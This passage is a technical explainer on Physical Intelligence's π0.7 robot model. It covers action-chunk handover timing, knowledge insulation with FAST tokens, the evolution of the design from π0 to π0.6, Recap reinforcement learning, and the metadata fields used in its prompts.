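During training, the network receives the commands before command $d$ without noise, and a flow time of 1 marks them as final. Adaptive RMSNorm makes it easy to give these commands a different flow time from the rest, because each token can have its own scales. The loss counts errors only from command $d$ onwards, so the network learns to continue a motion that has already begun. When the robot is running, the clean commands come from the previous chunk.

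Black, Ren and colleagues compared the two versions in a simulator with fast-moving tasks. The trained version did better at delays of two or more steps, by a margin that grew with the delay, and very slightly worse at delays of zero or one. On real robots running π0.6, the two versions had similar success rates and speeds when building boxes and making espresso, but the trained version cut the total delay from 135 to 108 milliseconds. The main benefit shown on real robots was therefore reduced computation.

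The trained version holds only the first $d$ commands fixed and ignores the rest of the old chunk. Two 2026 methods restore some of the gradual transition. *Action-Prior Denoising for Smooth Real-Time Chunking* adds a stretch of softly constrained commands after the fixed ones during training, and *Learning Native Continuation for Action Chunking Flow Policies* gradually reduces the old chunk's influence.

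### One handover, step by step

In this example, a 50 Hz robot executes 25 commands from each chunk, the slowest run takes 127 milliseconds, and there is no network delay. The software computes chunk A and then chunk B. Chunk A is based on images taken at time 0, so it covers control steps 0 to 49.

| Time | Control step | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 s | 25 | The cameras supply new images and the run for chunk B starts. A's commands 25 to 31 become B's fixed start. |
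| 0.50–0.62 s | 25–31 | The robot executes these seven commands from A. |
| 0.627 s | between 31 and 32 | The run ends. B covers steps 25 to 74. |
| 0.64 s | 32 | The robot executes its first newly generated command from B. |
| 1.00 s | 50 | The run for the next chunk starts. |
| 1.14 s | 57 | The next chunk takes over from B. |

The robot executes 25 new commands from B, for steps 32 to 56. It never uses A's commands for steps 32 to 49, because B's commands for those steps are based on newer images. With the 38-millisecond variant, only two commands would be fixed, and the robot would switch to B at 0.54 seconds.

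Ai and colleagues trained π0.7 with simulated delays of 0 to 12 steps, which covers up to 240 milliseconds at 50 commands a second. On a mobile robot, Black, Galliker and Levine measured about 42 milliseconds of delay on top of the GPU's, from the network connection, image resizing and other overhead. If π0.7 has similar overhead, its worst-case delay would be about 170 milliseconds, or nine steps, which still leaves some margin.

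### Slow reactions

Even with smooth handovers, the robot can be slow to react. In the timeline, the commands from B that it is still executing at 1.12 seconds rely on images from 0.50 seconds. If someone moves the cup just after those images, the change first appears in the images at 1.00 seconds and first affects the motion at 1.14, a delay of up to 0.64 seconds. The maximum delay falls to 0.34 seconds with 15 commands per chunk and the fastest variant, and is about 0.8 to 1.4 seconds on the slower UR5e arms. During the delay, the PD controller can still return a bumped arm to its path, but it can't change the path.

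Park and Tulsiani make this objection to chunks in general, because the robot can't respond to anything it senses while it works through commands it has already received. Black, Galliker and Levine's simulations support them. In tasks that involved throwing, catching and balancing, RTC always did better when it executed fewer commands before computing a new chunk.

π0.7 could probably update more often than it does. A run of 127 milliseconds would allow a new chunk every seven steps, which would cut the longest delay from 0.64 to 0.28 seconds but keep the GPU busy almost all the time. Ai and colleagues don't report a test of shorter intervals. Most of their tasks, such as folding laundry, building boxes and peeling vegetables, involve objects that stay put until the robot moves them, so slow reactions may have cost little.

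πR², Park and Tulsiani's own method, updates different inputs at different rates. Joint readings are quick to process and reach the action-generating network at every step. Images and text are slow, so the backbone processes them in the background and the network uses the latest finished result. The method also keeps a rolling list of commands in which the next ones are nearly free of noise and the most distant are pure noise. One flow step is then enough to finish the next few commands.

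When applied to GR00T N1.7, NVIDIA's robot model, the method produced updated actions 25 times a second, about four times as often as before. On real robots, success rates rose by up to 30% compared with the strongest alternative. The faster updates help most with events the robot can sense through its joints, such as an unexpected contact or a slipping object. If someone moves a cup without touching the robot, the change appears only in the images, which the model still processes more slowly.

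π0.7 would need some rebuilding to use this method. Its joint readings enter through the backbone, so the action expert would need a new input to receive them directly. π0 did send the joint readings to its action expert, so there is a precedent in the company's own work.

*FluentAct* (Bao, Shang and colleagues, 2026) instead reduces the number of passes through the action expert to two. The first generates the average of each pair of neighbouring commands, and the second the difference within each pair. Further training on pairs of candidate chunks, ranked by how well they continue the old motion, reduced the jump at the handover by 21.3% in simulation. The median time from a request to the handover was 153 milliseconds on a consumer graphics card, 32.5% less than for π0.5. The robot can therefore react sooner, but it still commits to a chunk, so new images can't change the commands already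 under way.

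## How the backbone and the action expert are trained together

The backbone starts training with Gemma's pretrained parameters, while a new action expert normally starts with random ones. Training adjusts both using gradients, which give the direction in which to change each parameter to reduce the error. The software computes gradients backwards from the output, so an error in the predicted motion changes the expert's parameters and, through the attention layers that connect the two networks, the backbone's as well.

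Those changes can damage the backbone. An untrained expert can't yet use the backbone's activations, so its early gradients contain little information about how to improve them, but they still change the backbone's parameters. *APT* (Xu, Zhu et al., 2026) describes a further problem with robot data. Each recording pairs a long series of images and actions with a single instruction, so an untrained expert can reduce much of its error by using the images and ignoring the text. Its gradients then also weaken the backbone's language ability.

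The robot follows instructions less reliably when training lets gradients from the action expert flow into the backbone. *Knowledge Insulating Vision-Language-Action Models* (Driess, Springenberg et al., 2025) gives an example from π0, which was trained this way. The robot was told to put a spoon in a bin but picked up a piece of trash instead.

As a remedy, Driess and colleagues tried freezing the backbone and training only the expert, and they report 0% performance. General vision-language models are trained on almost no robot data, so their activations don't contain enough of the information the expert needs to control an arm.

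### Knowledge insulation

π0.7 uses knowledge insulation, the recipe that Driess and colleagues developed at Physical Intelligence. The backbone learns about motion by predicting FAST tokens, a compressed code for the recorded actions, and the expert's gradients never reach it. With one second of carrot peeling as the training example, the steps are:

1. The software takes the recorded chunk of 50 commands and prepares two versions, a list of FAST tokens and a noisy chunk for flow matching.
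2. The backbone processes the images and the prompt. It then predicts each FAST token from these inputs and the FAST tokens before it.
3. The software scores the predictions by cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the backbone gave to the right token. A probability of 0.9 costs about 0.11, and a probability of 0.25 costs about 1.39.
4. The expert attends to the backbone's activations for the images and prompt, and predicts the velocity that leads from the noise to the recorded motion. The software scores this by squared error.
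5. The cross-entropy gradient updates the backbone. The squared-error gradient updates the expert and stops at the connection to the backbone.

In the notation of the earlier sections, with $\theta_b$ for the backbone's parameters and $\theta_e$ for the expert's, the combined loss for one example is

$$L = \underbrace{-\sum_j m_j \log p_{\theta_b}(y_j \mid y_{<j}, O, C)}_{\text{updates only } \theta_b} \;+\; \underbrace{\alpha\, m_A\, \big\lVert v_{\theta_e}\big(A^{\tau}, \tau, \mathrm{sg}(h_{\theta_b})\big) - (A-\epsilon)\big\rVert^2}_{\text{updates only } \theta_e}$$

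Here $y_j$ are the tokens to predict, which can be FAST tokens or ordinary text, and $h_{\theta_b}$ are the keys and values that the backbone computes from the observations and prompt. The switch $m_j$ is 1 or 0 and turns off the first term for tokens that the backbone doesn't have to predict. The switch $m_A$, also 1 or 0, turns off the second term for examples without actions, such as a captioned photograph.

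The stop-gradient, $\mathrm{sg}$, returns its input unchanged, but the software treats the output as a constant when it computes gradients. In each attention layer, an action token's query $q$ is compared with a backbone token's key $k$ to give the score $q \cdot \mathrm{sg}(k)$, which determines how much of the backbone token's value, $\mathrm{sg}(v)$, is mixed in. The expert can therefore learn which backbone tokens to use, but its loss can't change how the backbone computes their keys and values. *FineART* (2026), which describes another robot model trained this way, derives that the flow-matching loss has zero gradient for every backbone parameter. The stop-gradient affects only training, so it adds no delay when the robot runs.

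The number $\alpha$ sets the weight of the flow-matching term. When both terms update the backbone, $\alpha$ has to balance their effects on it. With the stop-gradient, the two terms update different parameters, and Driess and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 1.

### How FAST compresses an action chunk

The backbone was pretrained largely to predict the next token, so motion written as tokens suits it well. The simplest encoding, which RT-2 used, has one token for every number, so an action chunk for a typical two-armed robot takes 700 tokens.

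In *FAST*, Pertsch, Stachowicz and colleagues (2025) found another drawback besides length. At 50 commands a second, neighbouring commands are almost identical, so a model can get a low error by repeating the last token, without learning much. They showed this by training a small model to draw a smooth curve through four points. As they sampled the curve more finely, from 25 up to 800 points, the error grew until the model just copied the first value.

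FAST removes most of this repetition with the discrete cosine transform, which JPEG also uses to compress images. For example, four commands for two joints might move the first joint through 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 and keep the second at 0.2. These values have already been normalised so that nearly all commands in the training data lie between −1 and 1.

| Step | First joint | Second joint |
|---|---|---|
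| Normalised commands | 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 | 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 |
| Cosine transform | 0.80, −0.45, 0.00, −0.03 | 0.40, 0, 0, 0 |
| Multiply by 10 and round | 8, −4, 0, 0 | 4, 0, 0, 0 |

The transform describes each joint's motion as a sum of waves. The first number it produces gives the overall level, and the rest give the size of each wave, from slowest to fastest. In smooth motion the fast waves are very small, so rounding turns most of their numbers into zeros.

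FAST then puts the numbers for both joints into one list, slowest waves first: 8, 4, −4, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0. Finally, byte-pair encoding, a method that chatbots also use for text, replaces common combinations of numbers with single tokens. If one token stands for five zeros, the chunk takes four tokens instead of eight. Decoding the first joint gives 0.14, 0.29, 0.51 and 0.66, which are close to the original values but not exact.

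The saving is much larger on real data. Pertsch and colleagues compressed one-second chunks of shirt folding from 700 tokens to 53 on average. Recordings with fewer commands per second have less repetition to remove, so chunks recorded at 5 commands a second shrank only from 35 tokens to 20.

### Why the robot doesn't use FAST tokens

π0-FAST controls robots with FAST tokens alone, but each token takes a separate pass through the large backbone. Pertsch and colleagues measured about 750 milliseconds to generate a one-second chunk of actions on a consumer graphics card, compared with 100 milliseconds for π0, which uses an action expert. Most of π0.7's robots switch to a new chunk after half a second or less, so at 750 milliseconds they would keep running out of new commands. The rounding in FAST tokens also limits precision. π0.7 therefore uses FAST tokens only in training, and the action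 expert generates all the motion.

The attention mask stops the action expert from attending to the FAST tokens, and stops the backbone from attending to the expert's noisy action chunk. During training, the FAST tokens encode the motion that the expert must predict. If the expert could attend to them, it could learn to decode them instead of using the images, and it would fail on a real robot, where there are no such tokens. Similarly, when the noisy chunk has little noise, it is almost identical to the recorded motion, so a backbone that could attend to it could work out the FAST tokens from it.

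HybridVLA, an earlier model by another group, lets its discrete tokens attend to the noisy actions. Driess and colleagues retrained a slightly modified version on their own data, and it did far worse than their model at putting objects in a drawer. They attribute the difference largely to the attention mask.

### What Physical Intelligence's experiments found

Driess and colleagues tested a design based on π0, an older, smaller model than π0.7. They retrained the competing models on their own data and gave each one ten trials per task on real robots. In the drawer task, a one-armed robot in an unfamiliar setting had to open a drawer, put the right objects in and close it.

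| Model | Learns FAST tokens | Expert's gradients reach the backbone | Result on the drawer task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge insulation | yes | no | highest score |
| Joint training | yes | yes | trouble following instructions |
| π0 | no | yes | trouble following instructions |
| π0-FAST | yes | no expert | follows instructions, but slow and often fails to open the drawer |
| Frozen backbone | no | no | not viable |

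The insulated model also scored highest when the robot had to clear 12 objects from a table and sort them into two containers. π0-FAST did well on this task but took about twice as long to finish it. When trained on many kinds of robots, π0 needed 7.5 times as many training steps as the insulated model to reach similar performance. Learning two versions of each action adds about 20% to the computation needed for training, which is small compared with the reduction in training steps.

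The evidence for the stop-gradient alone is weaker than for the whole recipe. Joint training, which differs only in letting the gradients through, also did well at table clearing when trained on data from one kind of robot. Its problems with language largely disappeared when training included web data, such as captions and questions about images. Web data and the stop-gradient seem to preserve some of the same knowledge, and π0.7 uses both.

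The results on public benchmarks are also less clear. On robot tasks based on DROID, a public collection of recordings, the insulated model scored 0.55, π0 scored 0.49 and π0-FAST scored 0.45, each with an uncertainty of 0.09. On the long tasks in LIBERO, a simulated benchmark, the insulated model scored 85.8%, below the 94.5% of OpenVLA-OFT, a model that predicts all its actions in parallel.

### Does the backbone lose anything it needs?

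The argument for insulation has four premises:

1. Gradients from an untrained expert damage the backbone's pretrained knowledge.
2. The robot needs that knowledge to follow instructions.
3. The backbone must still learn from robot data, because a frozen one fails.
4. FAST tokens can teach the backbone everything about motion that the expert needs from it.

If all four hold, blocking the gradient protects the backbone without making control worse. Driess and colleagues write that the block is sensible "if and only if" the backbone also learns to predict actions.

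Independent evidence also suggests that gradients from an added network can damage the backbone and its use of language. *Wiring Matters* (2026) tests a different addition to a robot model, a small network that predicts how the robot can use an object. The model averaged 96.2% on LIBERO when that network's gradient was blocked from the backbone and 85.5% when it was let through, which was 7.6 points worse than having no added network. Success stayed at 100% on tasks with one easily recognised object and fell on tasks where the robot needed the instruction to choose correctly. *LabVLA* (2026), which describes a model for laboratory robots, also reports that training the backbone on the flow-matching loss made its activations less reliable.

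Xu and colleagues agree about the damage but attribute it to the expert's random starting weights. They trained the expert on images and actions without any text, then trained both networks together. In simulated tests with unfamiliar objects, this model succeeded 84% of the time with the gradients let through and 74% with them blocked. In unfamiliar surroundings, the blocked version did slightly better, at 62% to 58%. But the blocked version seems to have had no FAST tokens or other training for the backbone, so it didn't meet the condition that Driess and colleagues set. The result still suggests that the gradients do much less harm once the expert has had some training.

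The premise about FAST tokens has the most evidence against it. The X Square Robot Team's *Wall-OSS-0.5 Technical Report* (2026) compares four ways of training a 4-billion-parameter model for five tasks on real robots. All four use web-style image and text data.

| Training method | Average task progress |
|---|---|
| Action tokens, gradients let through | 57.0% |
| Action tokens, gradients blocked at first and then let through | 49.6% |
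| No action tokens, gradients let through | 36.6% |
| Action tokens, gradients blocked | 31.9% |

The insulated model came last, although it did marginally better than the others at answering questions about images. Its expert also ended training with a higher flow-matching error than the best model's expert. After the early part of training, the flow-matching loss supplied only about 5% of the backbone's updates, but that share apparently contained something that the action tokens didn't. The team used its own action tokens rather than FAST, so it didn't test π0.7's exact recipe.

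The cleanest comparison is in *Should the Action Expert Train the VLM?* (Hancock, Li and colleagues, 2026), which turns the action tokens and the stop-gradient on and off separately and keeps the rest of the setup the same. The table shows how much of a simulated driving route or robot task each version completed when both networks trained together from the start. The robot models are a reimplementation of π0.5 and the open model MolmoAct2.

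| Action tokens | Gradients | Driving | π0.5 reimplementation | MolmoAct2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | blocked | 60.0% | 19.5% | 22.0% |
| yes | let through | 70.3% | 30.7% | 24.3% |
| no | blocked | 42.5% | 10.3% | 14.5% |
| no | let through | 60.1% | 32.9% | 36.5% |

Blocking the gradients lowered the score in every pair. The drop was usually smaller with action tokens, which fits the idea that the tokens replace part of the missing signal. Blocking also did not consistently improve the driving model's written explanations. But it made almost no difference to the score when Hancock and colleagues trained the driving backbone on action tokens first and added the expert later. The model scored 64.8% with blocking and 64.6% without it.

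So blocking the gradient probably keeps the backbone from learning something useful for control, at least with limited data. One likely reason is that FAST rounds away small details of a motion, while flow matching trains on exact commands. Another is that the expert attends to the backbone's keys and values in every layer, and the backbone can predict the right tokens without producing the keys and values most useful to the expert. Hancock and colleagues didn't test for a cause, so both explanations are guesses.

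The size of the loss is harder to estimate for π0.7. Hancock and colleagues trained each version only once and tested only in simulation. Their π0.5 reimplementation learned mainly from DROID, which has 350 hours of recordings. The published π0.5, which Physical Intelligence trained on more than 10,000 hours, reached 40.0% on the same robot tasks in another group's tests, higher than any of the four versions. A large enough dataset may make up for much of the training signal that the stop-gradient blocks. *Are Foundation Models the Route to Full-Stack Transfer in Robotics?* (2026) describes π0.6 as training both networks in a single phase. If π0.7 does the same, it uses the schedule in which blocking the gradient reduced the driving model's performance most.

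Ai and colleagues don't report a version of π0.7 trained without the stop-gradient. Training on web data already partly protects the backbone, so the stop-gradient may add little to π0.7's ability to follow instructions, and it may reduce the model's dexterity somewhat.

The choice of code also matters, even though the robot never uses it. Driess and colleagues found that using one token per number worked better than using no action tokens, but worse than FAST. The X Square Robot Team replaced FAST with a learned code that also takes the camera images into account, and average progress on four real tasks rose from 29.3% to 48.1%. The expert generated the motion with both codes. *ActionPiece* (2026) lists several other learned codes newer than FAST, so π0.7's backbone might well benefit from one of them.

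### The training data and what each source can train

Under this loss, only examples with recorded actions can train the action expert, while any example with tokens to predict can train the backbone. Ai and colleagues list the data sources below but don't say which network each one trains. The last two columns are inferences from the loss.

| Source | Backbone | Action expert |
|---|---|---|
| Human-operated robot demonstrations, including poor and failed ones | yes, through FAST tokens | yes |
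| Autonomous runs by earlier models, some with human corrections | yes, through FAST tokens | yes |
| Open-source robot datasets | yes, through FAST tokens | yes |
| Video of people doing tasks, filmed from their own viewpoint | probably, through text | probably not |
| Web data: finding objects, describing their attributes, answering questions about images, and plain text | yes, through text | no |
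| Captions for web videos and the company's robot videos | yes, through text | no |

The autonomous runs include some from versions of π0.6 that had improved at single tasks by reinforcement learning, that is, by learning from the results of their own attempts. Ai and colleagues excluded autonomous runs of the tasks they used to test generalisation, so π0.7 could not learn those tasks from earlier models' attempts.

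Of the data sources, human video has the least certain role in training the action expert. It contains no robot commands, so it can train the expert only if someone first converts people's hand movements into actions, which Ai and colleagues don't describe doing. They do use human video to train the separate image generator.

The action expert never trains on web data, so that data can influence the robot's motion only through the backbone's activations. Driess and colleagues tested this with a mobile robot that had to move unfamiliar objects from a kitchen counter into a drawer. Adding web data made a particularly large difference to how often the robot went for the right object.

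## How the design grew from π0 and π0.5

Physical Intelligence developed π0.7 by revising one basic design over about 18 months. π0.7 keeps the two networks introduced with π0.6 in November 2025, Gemma 3 4B and an 860-million-parameter expert.

The values in the table come from the company's papers, except for π0.6's image size and number of flow steps. Those two come from a Chinese-language summary of the π0.6 model card, papernotes' *π₀.₆ Model Card*. OpenTau, which also cites the card, has the same figures.

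| | π0 | π0.5 | π0.6 | π0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published | October 2024 | April 2025 | November 2025 | April 2026 |
| Backbone | PaliGemma (3 billion parameters) | PaliGemma | Gemma 3 4B | Gemma 3 4B |
| Action expert | 300 million | 300 million | 860 million | 860 million |
| Image size in pixels | not in the paper | not in the paper | 448×448 | 448×448 |
| Frames per camera | 1 | 1 | 1 | up to 6 history frames |
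| Flow steps per chunk | 10 | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| Joint readings | projected token in the expert | text tokens in the backbone | text tokens in the backbone | projected tokens in the backbone |
| Action training | flow matching | FAST tokens first, then flow matching as well | FAST tokens and flow matching, with the expert's gradients blocked | same as π0.6 |
| Prompt | task name or short description of a step | task, subtask, type of command | task, subtask, optional metadata | task, subtask, speed, quality, mistakes, type of command, subgoal images |

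OpenTau gives 224×224 pixels for π0.5, but that figure comes from another company's code and not from Physical Intelligence.

### π0: a separate expert for motion

Black and colleagues wanted π0 to combine the general knowledge of a web-trained model with smooth control at up to 50 commands a second. Earlier VLAs mostly represented actions as tokens, as RT-2 did, and had great difficulty with dexterous tasks such as folding laundry. π0 instead used flow matching to generate actions.

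The idea for π0's network came from Transfusion, which trains a single transformer on both text and continuous data such as images. Black and colleagues found that π0 worked better when the robot's tokens had their own set of weights, which became the action expert. In π0, the action expert processed the joint readings as well as the actions. PaliGemma's pretraining had not included joint readings, so the attention mask stopped the image and text tokens from attending to them. This kept PaliGemma's computation close to what it had been during pretraining.

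Uneven training data was already a problem for π0. Its pretraining used about 10,000 hours of the company's own recordings, from 68 tasks and seven robot configurations, and an open dataset from 22 robots. Training only on this broad mixture doesn't teach a model to work efficiently, but training only on skilled recordings doesn't teach it to recover from mistakes, because those recordings rarely contain any.

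Black and colleagues trained π0 in two rounds. The first used the whole data mixture and produced a model that could do many tasks, but only at "rudimentary proficiency". The second used carefully chosen recordings of one difficult task, such as folding laundry. π0.7 doesn't need a separate round for each task, largely because the labels in its prompt let it train on good and bad recordings together.

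### π0.5: subtasks and unfamiliar homes

π0.5 kept both of π0's networks at the same size. Its developers wanted a mobile robot to clean kitchens and bedrooms in homes that weren't in the training data, and most of their changes were to the training.

For the first 280,000 training steps, π0.5 had no action expert. The backbone learned to predict FAST tokens, the compressed code for motion, along with ordinary text. The developers then added an expert with random parameters and trained both networks for another 80,000 steps. They wanted to combine the faster training of FAST tokens with the faster motion generation of flow matching.

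The joint readings also moved into the backbone's input, as text. The training schedule is probably the reason, because a backbone that has to predict motion without an action expert needs those readings in its own input.

The loss in the *π0.5* paper has no stop-gradient. Physical Intelligence announced π0.5 on 22 April 2025, and on 28 May it announced knowledge insulation, the recipe that blocks the expert's gradients. According to papernotes, the π0.5 weights the company later released are an improved version trained with knowledge insulation. The name π0.5 therefore refers to two models trained differently, and results for one may not hold exactly for the other.

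π0.5 also writes its own subtask instructions. Given the task "put away the dishes", it first writes a next step, such as "pick up the plate", and then generates the motion for that step. With $\ell$ for the task, $u$ for the subtask, $O$ for the observations and $A$ for the action chunk, the two stages are

$$\pi_\theta(A, u \mid O, \ell) = \pi_\theta(u \mid O, \ell)\;\pi_\theta(A \mid O, u)$$

The last factor does not include the task $\ell$, so the motion depends on the task only through the subtask. If the model generates a bad subtask, nothing else in the text can correct the motion.

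The developers tested several ways of choosing subtasks in mock homes. π0.5 did best when it chose its own subtasks, better even than when a human expert chose them. It did second best with no subtasks at run time, so much of the benefit came from learning to predict them during training. Leaving subtask prediction out of training too made the results significantly worse, and using GPT-4 to choose the subtasks gave the worst results.

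Only about 400 hours of the training data came from mobile robots, recorded in about 100 homes. In the first phase, 97.6% of the training examples came from other sources, such as stationary robots, laboratory recordings and the web. The developers varied the number of locations in the mobile data from 3 to 104, and performance in unfamiliar homes generally rose with the number. With 104 locations, the model did about as well as one trained on recordings from the test homes. Without the other data sources, a model did much worse, even when its mobile recordings came from the test homes.

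The developers also trained a version of π0 with π0.5's two-phase method and robot recordings, but without web data or subtask prediction. This version picked the object named in an instruction almost as often as π0.5 did, and far more often than the original π0. On whole household tasks, π0.5 did clearly better than both versions of π0. So FAST tokens seem to explain most of the improvement in following simple instructions, while finishing a long task also needed the web and subtask data.

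The tag for joint or end-effector commands in π0.7's prompt also comes from π0.5. But π0.5's second training phase used only successful robot recordings below a certain length, so it had less need for labels about quality or speed.

### π0.6: the networks that π0.7 kept

For π0.6, Physical Intelligence replaced PaliGemma with Gemma 3 4B, enlarged the action expert from 300 million to 860 million parameters, and added data from several robot platforms (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025, *π\*0.6*). π0.6 also used knowledge insulation. It still generated its own subtasks, but its motion now depended on both the subtask and the overall task.

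Each pass through the larger expert takes nearly three times as much computation as before, but the number of flow steps fell from ten to five. The expert's computation per chunk therefore grew by only about 40%, from ten passes through 300 million parameters (3 billion in total) to five passes through 860 million (4.3 billion).

The larger images may not have increased the backbone's computation. A 224-pixel image cut into 14-pixel patches gives 16×16 = 256 tokens, the same number that Gemma 3 produces at any resolution. If OpenTau is right about the image size in π0.5, the backbone in π0.6 received the same number of tokens per image even though the images had four times the area, and only the vision encoder did more computation.

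papernotes gives 63 milliseconds for one run of π0.6 with three cameras and five flow steps on an H100 GPU. The fastest variant of π0.7 takes 38 milliseconds with the same number of cameras and steps on the same type of GPU. The two models have the same backbone and the same size of expert, so most of the difference probably comes from better software or a different way of measuring, not from a lighter design.

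The model card compares π0.6 with the improved π0.5, neither fine-tuned for the individual tasks. According to papernotes' approximate reading of the charts, the success rate for taking laundry from a basket and folding it rose from about 0% with π0.5 to 65% with π0.6, and the rate for building a cardboard box rose from about 0% to 20%. Both models folded a shirt already lying flat on the table about 85% of the time, but π0.6 folded about 50 an hour, compared with 20 for π0.5.

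Those are large gains, but the card has no ablations, as papernotes points out. The backbone, expert, image size, training data and prompt all changed between the two models, so Gemma 3 may have contributed a lot or very little. The same uncertainty applies to π0.7.

### Whether π0.6 already had metadata

Sources differ on whether π0.6's prompt could include metadata. Ai and colleagues write that π0, π0.5 and π0.6 all used "a short textual description of the task" as their context, and they present episode metadata as an addition in π0.7. But according to papernotes, the π0.6 model card lists optional metadata among the inputs.

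The company's earlier documents support papernotes. Amin and colleagues define π0.6's language input as the task prompt plus further text with "metadata that further modulates how the task is performed". Physical Intelligence's *π\*0.6* (2025), an announcement from the same day as the card, also describes prompts annotated with the desired quality of execution. π0.6 therefore did accept metadata. The sentence in the π0.7 paper is a simplification that fits π0 well, π0.5 less well and π0.6 poorly.

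It is less clear what the metadata in π0.6 contained. The announcement mentions quality, but neither it nor Amin and colleagues list the labels, and according to papernotes, the model card has no example. Speed and mistake labels may have been new in π0.7, or π0.6 may have had early versions of them. Either way, π0.6 already had some metadata, so comparing it with π0.7 can't show the effect of adding metadata to a model that had none.

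### Recap and the π\*0.6 specialists

Physical Intelligence published π0.6 together with π\*0.6, a version that can improve through practice. A model that only imitates people makes small errors, such as placing the gripper slightly off target. Each error makes the scene a little less like the training recordings, which makes another error more likely. Recordings of the model's own attempts include these situations, but a model that simply copied them would learn to repeat its errors.

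Recap, Amin and colleagues' method, uses reinforcement learning to separate better actions in such recordings from worse ones. The name is short for "RL with Experience and Corrections via Advantage-conditioned Policies".

The separation depends on a value function, a second network that estimates how many control steps remain until the task succeeds. It has the same design as π0.6, but its backbone has only 670 million parameters. A person marks each attempt as a success or a failure. Each step has a reward of −1, except the last, which has a reward of 0 if the attempt succeeded and a large negative number if it failed. For an attempt that will succeed, the value $V$ of a scene is therefore minus the number of steps left.

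The advantage measures whether the robot made more or less progress than expected over the next $N$ steps:

$$\mathrm{Adv}_t = \sum_{k=t}^{t+N-1} r_k + V(o_{t+N}) - V(o_t)$$

Here $r_k$ is the reward at step $k$ and $o_t$ is the observation at step $t$. Suppose a robot is making espresso and the value function estimates that 2,000 steps remain. The robot then spends 50 steps picking up the portafilter, the handled basket that holds the ground coffee. After a good grasp, the estimate might be 1,920, so the advantage would be −50 − 1,920 + 2,000 = 30. After a grasp at a bad angle, the estimate might be 2,300 because the basket will be hard to fit into the machine, so the advantage would be −350. The bad grasp gets a low advantage even though the trouble only appears later. Amin and colleagues scale the values to between −1 and 0, but the principle is the same.

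The software adds "Advantage: positive" to the prompt if the advantage is above a threshold for the task, and "Advantage: negative" otherwise. Human corrections always count as positive. π\*0.6 then trains on all the recordings, good and bad, and learns which kind of motion goes with each label. When the robot is working, the prompt contains the positive label. Apart from this extra line of text, the model is the same as π0.6.

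A specialist is a copy of π\*0.6 that the company has fine-tuned for one task. Fine-tuning starts with human demonstrations of the task. The robot then practises, and an operator sometimes takes over when it goes wrong. The developers retrain the value function and the specialist on everything recorded for that task so far, and they can repeat the cycle. Each retraining starts from the general pretrained model, which keeps the specialist from drifting over several rounds.

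For folding T-shirts and shorts, each of two rounds used 300 attempts on four robots and no human corrections. The number folded per hour rose by 50% overall. For box building, each round used 600 unaided attempts and 360 with corrections. Output fell after the first round but had doubled by the end of the second. In a narrower test, the specialist had to fold a shirt with the collar facing up, from a starting position that often made the earlier model fail. It succeeded 97% of the time after two rounds of 600 attempts.

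Practice more than doubled hourly output in espresso making and in folding varied laundry, and roughly halved the failure rate. The baseline model was already fine-tuned on demonstrations, so these gains come from the practice data and not just from specialisation. The final specialists succeeded more than 90% of the time on every task except varied laundry, and one made espresso for 13 hours straight.

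Amin and colleagues also tried two standard methods of learning from the same T-shirt recordings. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which adjusts the model directly towards actions with a higher advantage, needed such small updates to stay stable that it didn't perform well. Advantage-weighted regression, which gives bad actions little weight in training, reached a reasonable success rate but produced a slower robot. Recap did far better than either, although the comparison slightly favoured the other two methods because they could learn from attempts by robots that Recap had already improved.

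Recap still takes a lot of human work for each task. People judge the results, step in with corrections and reset the scene between attempts. It also produces a separate set of weights for each task, which is a problem for a robot that needs to make coffee and then fold laundry.

### π0.7: new inputs and the specialists' recordings

π0.7 gets around the need for separate weights by learning from the specialists' recordings. Ai and colleagues added the runs that π\*0.6 made during reinforcement learning to the training data for the general model. They call this a kind of distillation, but unlike Gemma 3's it involves no matching of probabilities. π0.7 just learns to reproduce the recorded actions, as it does with human demonstrations. The training they describe for π0.7 has no value function and no practice rounds of its own.

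The runs include failures and slow early attempts as well as the specialists' best work, so π0.7 still needs a way to tell them apart. Its speed, quality and mistake labels serve roughly the same purpose as the advantage label in π\*0.6, but they are less precise in time. The value function in π\*0.6 scores every moment of a run, while the speed and quality labels describe a whole run and a mistake label covers one segment. People assign the quality and mistake labels.

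The network changed less between π0.6 and π0.7 than it appears from the table. Ai and colleagues built π0.7 on π0.6-MEM, the version of π0.6 with the memory system, which already had image history and projected joint readings. The main new inputs are the subgoal images and the fuller text prompt. The separate high-level policy also now writes the subtasks, which the model used to write itself.

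## The prompt: what to do and how to do it

If every peeling recording came with the same prompt, "peel vegetables", nothing in the text would show π0.7 which recordings to imitate.

Suppose the operator picks up the peeler cleanly in 70% of the recordings and fumbles it in the other 30%. With $m$ for the manner of the recording and $\ell$ for the task, the recorded motions follow

$$p(A \mid O, \ell) = \sum_m p(m \mid O, \ell)\; p(A \mid O, \ell, m)$$

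Without labels, a model learns the whole mixture on the left and fumbles about 30% of the time. Ai and colleagues write that such a model averages different kinds of behaviour. Flow matching mostly avoids a literal average, as in the cup example, so the robot is more likely to work well at one moment and badly at the next. A skilled operator usually stays skilled for a whole job, but the model generates each chunk separately and can switch to the clumsy style at any point. If a job had ten steps like this one and the fumbles were independent, the robot would complete all ten without a fumble only about 3% of the time.

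With $m$ in the prompt, the model instead learns a separate distribution $p(A \mid O, \ell, m)$ for each manner and can produce actions in the good manner when the prompt specifies it.

### The peeling prompt, field by field

The text in the peeling example has six fields.

| Field | Value in the example | What it describes | Where the training label comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | peel vegetables | the whole episode | people |
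| Subtask | pick up the peeler | the current segment | people |
| Speed | 8000 | the length of the whole episode | the recording itself |
| Quality | 5 | the whole episode, from 1 to 5 | people |
| Mistake | false | the current segment | people |
| Control mode | joint | the type of command to output | the type of command in the example |

The task and subtask describe what to do. The task, such as "peel vegetables", stays the same for the entire job, while the subtask, such as "pick up the peeler", changes once the robot completes it. In π0.5, the motion depended only on the subtask. π0.7 receives both texts, so it still has the task to guide it when the subtask is badly worded.

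The episode metadata has three fields, speed, quality and mistake, which describe how the job was done. The speed field gives the episode's length in steps, rounded to the nearest 500, so a higher number means a slower job. A value of 8000 covers episodes of about 7,750 to 8,250 steps, which take 155 to 165 seconds at 50 commands a second. On the UR5e arms, which run at 20 commands a second, the same value would mean 400 seconds.

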